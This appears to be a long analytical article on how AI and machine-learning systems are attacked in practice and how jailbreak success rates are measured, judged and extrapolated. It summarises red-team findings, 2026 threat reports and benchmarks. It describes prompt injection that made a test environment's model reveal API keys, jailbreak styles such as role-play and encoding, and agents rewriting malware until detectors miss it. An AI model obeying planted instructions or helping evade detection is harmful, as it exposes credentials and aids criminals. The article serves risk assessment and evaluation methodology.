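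Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose detector uses deep learning to spot phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector couldn't confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. From the rest, the researchers picked out 100 pages that seemed designed to evade detection. The scammers had used decades-old tricks that require no knowledge of the detector, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

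This is good evidence that crude tricks trouble a modern detector in real use. It's weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better, because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A page optimised until the detector confidently passed it as harmless would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)" when it comes to whether real attackers compute gradients. Other researchers still cite the work for the lack of evidence, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) does for systems that detect network intrusions, but such citations add no new evidence to a search made in 2022.

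Real systems also give attackers less access and feedback than the models in experiments. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including long runs of queries, so few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The verdict is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that commercial image classifiers also resist attacks better than published success rates suggest, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

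Apruzzese and colleagues also object to judging an attack only by the number of queries it uses. They studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

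Researchers rarely measure the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning. Three of the 88 gave a monetary cost, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort.

### What Microsoft's testers found

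*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. People design the attacks, and a program called PyRIT helps them generate prompts, run attacks at scale and score the answers. The team also takes the role of ordinary users, who may get harmful output without trying.

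The testers found that basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one model that accepts text and images, the safeguards usually held against harmful requests in text but often failed when the requests were in images. In another operation, the testers extracted private user data from a product by combining prompt injection with the product's ability to run code. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

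Some of the flaws had nothing to do with AI. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, common video software, with a well-known type of vulnerability. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video and possibly reached the company's internal systems. The product's developers updated the software and isolated it from the network. Testing the model would not have found this flaw, and the bank's assistant, which also accepts uploads from customers, could easily have a similar one.

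Bullwinkel and colleagues support their claim about simple methods with case studies rather than counts of how often each kind of method worked. Their testers are professionals imitating criminals, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what criminals do. Their explanation is more useful than the claim. They say real attackers avoid laborious methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. They wrote that in January 2025, and jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes experts hours. If the explanation is right, anyone determined to get forbidden output from those models will have to use more laborious methods, though most people will probably switch to a less protected model.

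### Attacks documented in 2026

AI companies publish threat reports about the attackers they catch. Many of the cases involve people who use AI alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Fewer cases show how an AI product itself failed. Anthropic's September report contains several, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has published others in the February and May 2026 editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

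Several of these attackers wanted an *API key*, a code that works like a password and lets a program use a paid AI service.

| Target | Reported by | What the attackers needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI vendor's automated test environment | Anthropic | A way to get text into it | The environment obeyed planted instructions and held working API keys |
| LiteLLM, free software that connects products to AI models | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Its public code | Checks on changes to the software |
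| Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent | Google Threat Intelligence Group | The public format for add-ons | Vetting of add-ons |
| Gemini's hidden reasoning | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Ordinary access | Nothing lasting, since Google noticed in real time |
| Claude's hidden reasoning | Anthropic | Ordinary access | The measures that conceal the reasoning |
| Claude, as a tool for dating fraud | Anthropic | Ordinary access | Safeguards that saw one conversation at a time |
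| Claude, as a tool for a political hacker | Anthropic | API keys that customers had left exposed | Customers' care of their keys |

None of these attackers seems to have needed inside knowledge of a model. In the first case, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking sites used a prompt injection to get the model in the vendor's test environment to reveal keys for several AI providers. The group went on to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, changing its attack only slightly from one to the next. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but, according to Anthropic, failed in more than a dozen different attempts. The prompt injection was much like those in the research, but the theft was possible only because somebody had left working keys where the test environment's model could reach them.

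The attack on LiteLLM used ordinary malicious code and didn't require fooling a model. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for inserting the code into LiteLLM and several other popular tools. The code stole passwords and keys from companies that used the tools, and the group made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with extortion gangs. The OpenClaw add-ons were also ordinary malicious software, but the broad access that users give the agent made them more dangerous.

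From such cases, Google concludes that leading models are "highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers target the software around them. The claim about targets is well supported, but the claim about resilience needs some caution, because Google sells one of those models and the AI Security Institute's experts have jailbroken every system they tested. The same Google report describes attackers who tried to get past Gemini's safeguards just by telling the model to act as a security expert. The cases show where attackers got in, but those attackers may have had no need to try harder against the models themselves.

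The operators of the dating fraud didn't need to jailbreak Claude. They ran a group of apps on which about three in four profiles were AI characters, and users paid to keep talking to them. Claude wrote around 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions looked like those of a normal role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A test that scores answers one by one would probably have rated nearly all of these messages harmless.

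Other attackers reworded their requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the propagandist gave them neutral names and carried on.

The companies that tried to extract hidden reasoning behaved most like the attackers in papers. The lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests ran a black-box search. Google caught a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed groups it tracks, but frequent extraction attempts by companies and researchers. These attackers know machine learning well, and even partial success is useful to them because every extracted answer can become training data.

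The fixed query budget is also unrealistic for some attackers. The political hacker, who broke into at least 14 organisations, used only other people's API keys for a month. Criminals in another case used a victim's key for about three weeks. While the keys worked, their owners paid for the queries, and the traffic appeared to be theirs.

News reports suggest that more attacks are coming. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The hidden text is evidence of attempted attacks, but it doesn't establish that any agent sent money.

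### What the records miss

Public records are a poor guide to attacks that succeed unnoticed. If someone submits a subtly altered payslip and the bank's classifier accepts it, the upload and its label look ordinary in the log. The bank may never discover the fraud, or may discover it months later and blame a careless clerk. The AI Incident Database can include such a case only if someone recognises the attack and makes it public.

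AI providers also see only their own services, so someone who practises on an open-weight model at home appears in no provider's logs. Providers publish only a selection of the cases they do find. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity, which was not typical of misuse. That probably makes the average attacker look more sophisticated than they are, while the best attackers may look less sophisticated than they are because some attacks go undetected. Nobody can work out from these reports how common any kind of attack is.

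Solid examples show that real attackers use simple attacks, but the claim that sophisticated attacks are rare rests mostly on not having seen them. A bank has good reason to check for stolen keys and outdated software first, but it can't conclude that nobody will ever run a long search for inputs that fool its classifier.

### Cheaper attempts

The more recent objection to the guesswork view is that AI agents have made it easy for attackers to be persistent. An attacker used to need either skilled people or many attempts, as the two teams in the phishing contest illustrate. An agent can supply some of the skill and make the attempts, at any hour and against many targets at once.

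The clearest example is a Russian espionage group that used Claude. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and kept rewriting the malware until none did. As in a label-only attack on a classifier, the only feedback was "detected" or "not detected". Anthropic describes trial and error, with no gradients or boundary estimates. But researchers have long used such loops to argue that detectors are fragile, and here a real attacker ran one with little human effort.

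Agents have also sped up the search for ordinary software flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. In May, Google reported that criminals had a working attack on an unknown flaw. It believes they developed the attack with AI, the first such case it had seen.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI to carry out an operation, rather than for technical skill. Google described a similar move towards agents in September, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

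Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. In its view, AI has reduced the labour and skill each attack takes, while the possible reward has stayed much the same, so targets that once weren't worth attacking now are. The report describes some break-ins that took only two or three hours, which fits this explanation. But speed is only a rough indicator of labour and skill, and the report doesn't compare similar attacks with and without AI. People still chose the targets, and they directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

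There is strong evidence that agents save attackers work, but much less that attackers now use them to attack AI models with the kinds of searches described in papers. The attempts to extract hidden reasoning come closest to those searches, while the attacks on 30 AI companies mostly repeated one method that had already worked.

Automated search will probably spread first where a program can check by itself whether an attempt succeeded. It can test whether a stolen key works or whether a security product raises an alarm. It can also check attempts against the bank's upload classifier if the bank shows customers which type of document the classifier recognised. The sender of a malicious invoice normally gets no response, so an agent could write a thousand versions without learning which one was best.

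## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two rates be compared?

Most of the percentages in research on jailbreaks and prompt injection are *attack success rates*, or ASRs. An ASR is the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Despite the name, researchers often divide by the number of goals rather than the number of attacks. If a tester has *n* goals, such as 50 forbidden requests, and collects up to *K* responses for each, then

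ASR = (number of goals with at least one response that the judge counts as a success) / *n*

Suppose a red team wants the bank's assistant to make 50 different false statements, and makes ten attempts at each. It succeeds with only 20 of the statements, once each. The ASR is correctly given as 20/50 = 40% if the team counts statements, or as 20/500 = 4% if it counts attempts. This difference in counting is why Claude Opus 4.5 looked much safer by attempts than by scenarios in the 2025 prompt injection competition.

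### Two conditions for comparing rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from medicine. If a larger share of patients survive for two years on a new treatment than survive for three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Both rates may be accurate, but they measure survival over different periods. A larger trial or a test of statistical significance wouldn't make them comparable.

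An ASR is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability, and people who compare two ASRs want to compare those probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make the comparison legitimate. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures the probability it stands for.

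A tester needs a threat model to know which probability an ASR represents. The threat model defines success, the range of goals, and the attacker's resources and information. The test uses a judge to approximate the definition of success and a list of prompts to approximate the range of goals, and either approximation can be poor.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison that fails the first condition. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older attack called GCG succeeded 31% of the time. GCG adds a string of optimised tokens to the request, and Huang and colleagues collected one response per request for it. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model picks its words. For each request, they collected eight responses from each of 49 configurations, or 392 in total, and a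 scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

The 31% is therefore the chance that a single response succeeds, while the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 does. If each response independently had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The newer method may be better than GCG, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, for example with the intermediate versions of the attack that its search produces.

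Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% in almost every configuration. It rose substantially only when they took the best of 49 responses and made the model's word choice more random. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study that used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. A new jailbreak tested with 50 tries per request should therefore have to outperform plain requests given the same number of tries.

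Two attacks that collect the same number of responses can still differ in how they search and how much computation they use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that wraps the request in fiction with one that repeatedly rewords it. On the model Vicuna, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64% when it could collect up to 25 responses, compared with 32% for the fiction attack, which could collect only one. With at most five responses each, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. But the rewording attack had also been cut from five parallel searches to one, so the results don't show which change mattered more. Rewording also needs extra model calls to write and check each new version, which a count of the target's responses doesn't include.

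### Settings and luck

Many automated attacks have adjustable settings, and papers tend to report the rate for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attacks on 100 requests under many settings. In one attack, a second model rewords the request. In the other, the attacker teaches the target a code and sends the request in that code. The results for the open model Mistral-7B were:

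| Attack | Best setting | Average over all settings | Requests that succeeded under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, 9 settings | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Code, 36 settings | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

They want researchers to publish all three figures, together with a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

(best − average) / best

This comes to 0.425 for the rewording attack and 0.803 for the code attack, whose best rate is about five times its average.

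One reason to report only the best rate is that attackers will use whichever setting works best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that this rate is worth reporting, but argue that it misses requests that succeed only under other settings. That is a good reason to report the last column, but a weaker reason to report the average, which depends on which settings are included. Fifteen of the 36 settings for the code attack never worked on Mistral-7B. If the researchers had left those out, the average would have risen from 15.9% to 27.3%, even though the attack would have been no more dangerous.

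The last column has the same problem as the comparison with GCG. It counts 36 responses per request, while the figure for the best setting counts only one. Nobody ran the best setting 36 times, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 81% to 100% came from varying the settings and how much from the extra attempts.

The ASR can vary between runs with the same settings, because both the target and the judge may answer differently each time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this in *The Great Pretender* with four attacks on five open models. They first counted an attack as successful after one "harmful" verdict from the judge, and then only after ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination they tested, though the attacks ranked in the same order. The judge's randomness caused the drop, which disappeared when they removed that randomness.

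The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, since the paper gives the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict ten times. But the experiment gives readers a good reason to check how many verdicts a paper required and how random its judge was, which Monteuuis and colleagues want every paper to disclose. Setting the randomness to zero may not make a test of a commercial model repeatable. When they did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it 20 harmless questions ten times each, its answers matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

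### Requests that aren't harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests they sent 50 times from a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote them to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not clearly harmful. This explains the high success rates more simply than the models being very unsafe, though they may have been.

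The political activities category had ten requests. Answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden but didn't give it enough detail to do it. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which surprised them because OpenAI explicitly prohibits such uses. The rate probably reflects answers to permitted questions at least as much as any weakness in the models' safeguards.

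Even if every request on a list is truly harmful, comparing attack success rates across categories can mislead. Nobody has a standard way to make requests about hate speech as difficult as requests about fraud, so a higher rate for fraud may only mean that the fraud requests were easier.

### How far can judges be trusted?

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests for each model, and judged the responses in three ways. The simplest method looked for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. The second used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. For the third, a language model scored whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The results for three of the attacks were:

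| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's final responses, they found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The trained classifier gave a much higher rate than the language model for translation and much lower rates for fiction and persuasion, so it is not consistently stricter or more lenient.

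*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests the accuracy of six published judges by comparing their verdicts with people's on two collections of labelled responses. The best, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the 400 responses in one collection and 95.2% of the 330 in the other. JADES's developers also created the first collection, so its result on the second is better evidence.

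A judge can match human labels on most responses and still be wrong about many of those it flags as successful attacks. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench matched human labels on 85.5% of the second collection, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Most responses in that collection were failed attacks, so even a modest false alarm rate produced many false alarms.

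Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found judges much less reliable in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They had people label more than 6,000 responses to attacks, and found that judges did only slightly better than chance. Both papers tested one of the judges, the HarmBench classifier. It agreed with people on 88.3% of the first collection in Mu's test, but Schwinn and colleagues found accuracies as low as 45%.

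The gap most likely comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. People labelled only those that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the main analysis then used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. A judge that shares the first judge's mistakes will flag nearly everything in such a set and be right about half the time. The result is good evidence that judges make the same mistakes, but it doesn't mean that they do no better than chance on an ordinary mix of responses, many of which are plain refusals. The paper's figures for the full collection also conflict, since the counts make most of the responses harmless and the percentages make most of them harmful.

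A panel of judges can't correct errors that its members share. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, found that reported success rates fell when three judges had to agree, most of all for attacks that had used a lenient judge. But Schwinn and colleagues found that on some kinds of request, judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

False alarms also favour attacks that make many attempts, since each response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues tested one attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

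Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. For one response per request, the ASR that the tester should expect to see is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the first system gets an ASR of 46% and the second gets 60%, because the judge's errors differ. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to count its responses as successes.

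Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of two real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper whose rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a second judge, based on ChatGPT, gave 64% and 36%. They therefore recommend checking a judge against human judgments separately for each model and each attack, since using the same judge for everything is not enough.

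### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons released a benchmark that deals with several of these problems (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It sends each model every harmful request twice, once unchanged and once rewritten as a jailbreak, and judges all the answers by the same standard. The unchanged requests serve as a *paired baseline*, so jailbreaks don't look effective merely because a model already answers harmful requests.

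The consortium chose popular open-weight models, based on downloads in the previous month. It had planned to test ten, but two became unavailable, leaving eight. The smaller class included Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the larger class included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The test covers only single text messages, so the results don't apply to agents or longer conversations.

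The 264 original requests, called seed prompts, cover 11 kinds of harm with 24 prompts each. The consortium started from about 12,000 public prompts, tried them on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It then preferred prompts that most of the models had handled safely, which left room for a jailbreak to increase the number of unsafe answers. Two people made the final choice.

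The jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners and community submissions. The developers tried different settings for each attack on three models, using a separate set of about 15 prompts, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They implemented twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge couldn't handle one properly. They also found out too late that Qwen 2.5 7B had helped to generate one attack and select settings, so the benchmark may make that model look more vulnerable than it is.

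The judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two questions. *Legitimization* is whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* is whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, an answer is unsafe if it scores 2 on either, but only enablement counts for privacy and sexual content. An answer that condemns forging payslips and then explains how to do it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it is unsafe. An answer that fully approves of forgery but contains nothing useful is also unsafe. The benchmark's unsafe-response rate therefore includes answers that give an attacker no real help, so it isn't comparable with an ASR from a judge that counts only useful answers.

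The headline measure is the *resilience gap*:

resilience gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

Across all models and attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The safe rate fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, which makes a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. These are some of the results by type of harm:

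| Type of harm | Unsafe at baseline | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crime and weapons, and these were the two areas where jailbreaks made the most difference. The baseline figures rest on few answers, though. With 24 prompts and eight models, there were 192 answers for each type of harm, so the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents three answers.

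Attacks based on role-play or templates had the highest average success rate, 35.7%, followed by attacks that put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Attacks that encoded or slightly altered the text stayed below 15%. The average gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different models, prompts, attacks and judging, so the smaller gap in the new version isn't evidence that models have become safer.

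### When the judge's errors are larger than the result

MLCommons checked its judge against 859 human-labelled responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The developers had chosen to favour false alarms over misses, but both rates were higher than they wanted.

The human labels are imperfect too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on whether an answer was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. They agreed less about legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person labelled the rest.

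It's tempting to use the two error rates to correct the benchmark's result, but that leads to nonsense. If the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and caught 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one of them was safe. It actually flagged 18.65% under attack. In the formula above, with *t* = 0.836 and *f* = 0.379, the true unsafe rate *a* would have to satisfy

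0.836*a* + 0.379(1 − *a*) = 0.1865

which gives *a* ≈ −0.42, or minus 42%. The judge must therefore have made errors at different rates in the benchmark than on the labelled responses.

A different mix of answers could explain this. The labelled responses came from only 15 seed prompts and a different group of 12 models, and included none from two of the attacks. The judge begins by looking for refusals, which are probably the easiest safe answers to recognise. If the benchmark contained more plain refusals than the labelled set, the judge would have raised fewer false alarms there. Nobody has published the false-alarm rate for the benchmark itself, and the true result depends heavily on it. Assuming that the judge still caught 83.6% of unsafe answers, the possibilities include:

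| Safe answers wrongly flagged | True unsafe rate under attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 18.65% | 0% |
| 37.9% | Impossible |

The 18.65% could therefore be too low or much too high. Maple, Yucel and colleagues write that the absolute rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates." Partly for this reason, MLCommons has not published each model's results by type of harm.

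### Models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative resilience gaps, which means that the judge flagged a smaller share of their answers to jailbreaks than of their answers to plain requests. The benchmark's developers offer several possible explanations. A model may fail to decode a disguised request and give a harmless answer, which would be poor protection because its successor may decode it. The judge may fail to decode a disguised answer. Or the model may refuse any request that looks like a jailbreak, which would stop the known attacks but might also block harmless requests that look similar.

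Judge errors can't be the only cause of these results if the judge makes them at the same rates in both conditions. By the formula, such errors multiply the true change by *t* − *f*, which shrinks the change but doesn't reverse it as long as the judge is better than chance. So either these models really gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, or the judge's error rates differed between the two conditions, and we can't tell which from the current results. The error rates could differ if, for example, a model answered a plain request with a long, safe discussion that the judge wrongly flagged as unsafe, but flatly refused the jailbreak.

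The choice of seed prompts may also have made the gap smaller. MLCommons used the benchmark's own judge to find prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two models. Some of those verdicts were probably false alarms, and prompts that cause false alarms would raise the baseline.

### Relative grades

The benchmark also grades each model on its unsafe-response rate divided by that of a reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "very good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "good", one from 1.5 to just under 3 is "fair", and one of 3 or more is "poor". "Excellent" instead requires an absolute rate of no more than 0.1%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for these relative grades because the same judge scores every model, so some of the shared error cancels out. They add that errors may differ between models, attacks and types of harm, in which case they wouldn't fully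 cancel out.

That defence works better for the order of the models than for their grades. Suppose the reference model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and another model 20% of the time. The true ratio is 4, which is graded "poor". If the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones for both models, the measured rates are 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio falls to 1.8, and the second model is graded "fair". The judge still puts the two models in the right order, but its false alarms have cut the ratio by more than half.

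## How does risk grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A judge's false alarms add up in the same way. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attempts.

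Real attempts often aren't independent. If someone sends 1,000 copies of one message to a filter that always gives the same verdict, they have in effect made one attempt. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) notes that mass attacks by computer worms typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. The formula overstates the risk from such attacks. It fits better when the attacker varies each attempt, or when the target's answers vary by chance, as a chatbot's do.

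### Why the average misleads

When a red team makes one attempt at each goal on a list, the ASR it reports is an estimate of the average *p*. Putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong result. Suppose half the goals have *p* = 0.1 and the other half have *p* = 0.0001. The average is then about 0.05.

| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved | Prediction from the average *p* |
|---|---|---|
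| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has achieved nearly all the easy goals and only about 1% of the hard ones. More attempts at the easy goals gain almost nothing, but their high *p* still keeps the average high. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, a prediction based on the average *p* overestimates the success of repeated attempts. To predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, a tester needs to know how *p* varies between goals, and especially how many goals have a very small *p*.

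### How exponential curves add up to a power law

For a single goal, the chance that the attacker has not yet succeeded falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many goals, this chance can fall much more slowly. After *k* attempts, an attacker has probably achieved most goals whose *p* (the chance of success per attempt) is well above 1/*k* and few whose *p* is well below it, so the share still unachieved depends on how many goals have a *p* close to zero.

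If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unachieved share is 1/(*k* + 1). It is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. Such a relationship, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, is called a *power law*.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. If the density of goals near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, then for large *k* the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. The reverse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a tail of very hard goals. For the even spread above, *b* is 1. A smaller *b* means more very hard goals and slower progress for the attacker.

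Researchers had found the power law in data before they could explain it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, recorded repeated attempts to get answers to 159 harmful requests and fitted the results with

−log ASR = *aN*⁻ᵇ

where *N* is the number of attempts at each request, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. If *b* were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve −log ASR. An attacker with an ASR of 50% would then reach 71% with ten times as many attempts and 84% with a hundred times as many.

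Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the attack success rate after 10,000 attempts with text, or 7,200 with images or audio. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

Not every model followed a power law. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to every request succeeding within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average down. The curve for Claude 3 Opus flattened out only because the program stopped trying a request once the automated judge reported a success, and people later rejected some of those successes.

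### Forecasts from fewer attempts

Later work has improved on fitting a straight line to the logarithms. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that the points on a success curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and that the power law may only appear after more attempts than the tester has made. Some straight-line forecasts in their tests gave success rates above 100%. The method proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues did better but consistently underestimated success after many attempts. Schaeffer and Kazdan worked on both papers, so they were partly correcting their own work.

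A tester could also measure each goal's success rate, *p*, separately and put it into the formula for repeated attempts. But if a goal never succeeds in the test, the tester will estimate *p* as zero and forecast that it never will, even if the true rate is just very low. A goal with *p* = 0.001 has a 90% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

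Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how *p* is spread across all the goals together, using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions. The success rate after *n* attempts then gives a forecast for a larger number, *N*:

ASR after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent *α* comes from the fitted curve and plays the same role as *b*. If 60% of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

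Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts at each goal, they forecast the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the goal-by-goal method. In the hardest case, they forecast 82.5% and the goal-by-goal method gave 67.0%, while the measured ASR was 88.6%. These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but both the forecasts and the measured figures rely on automated judges, so part of the growth in ASR may be false alarms.

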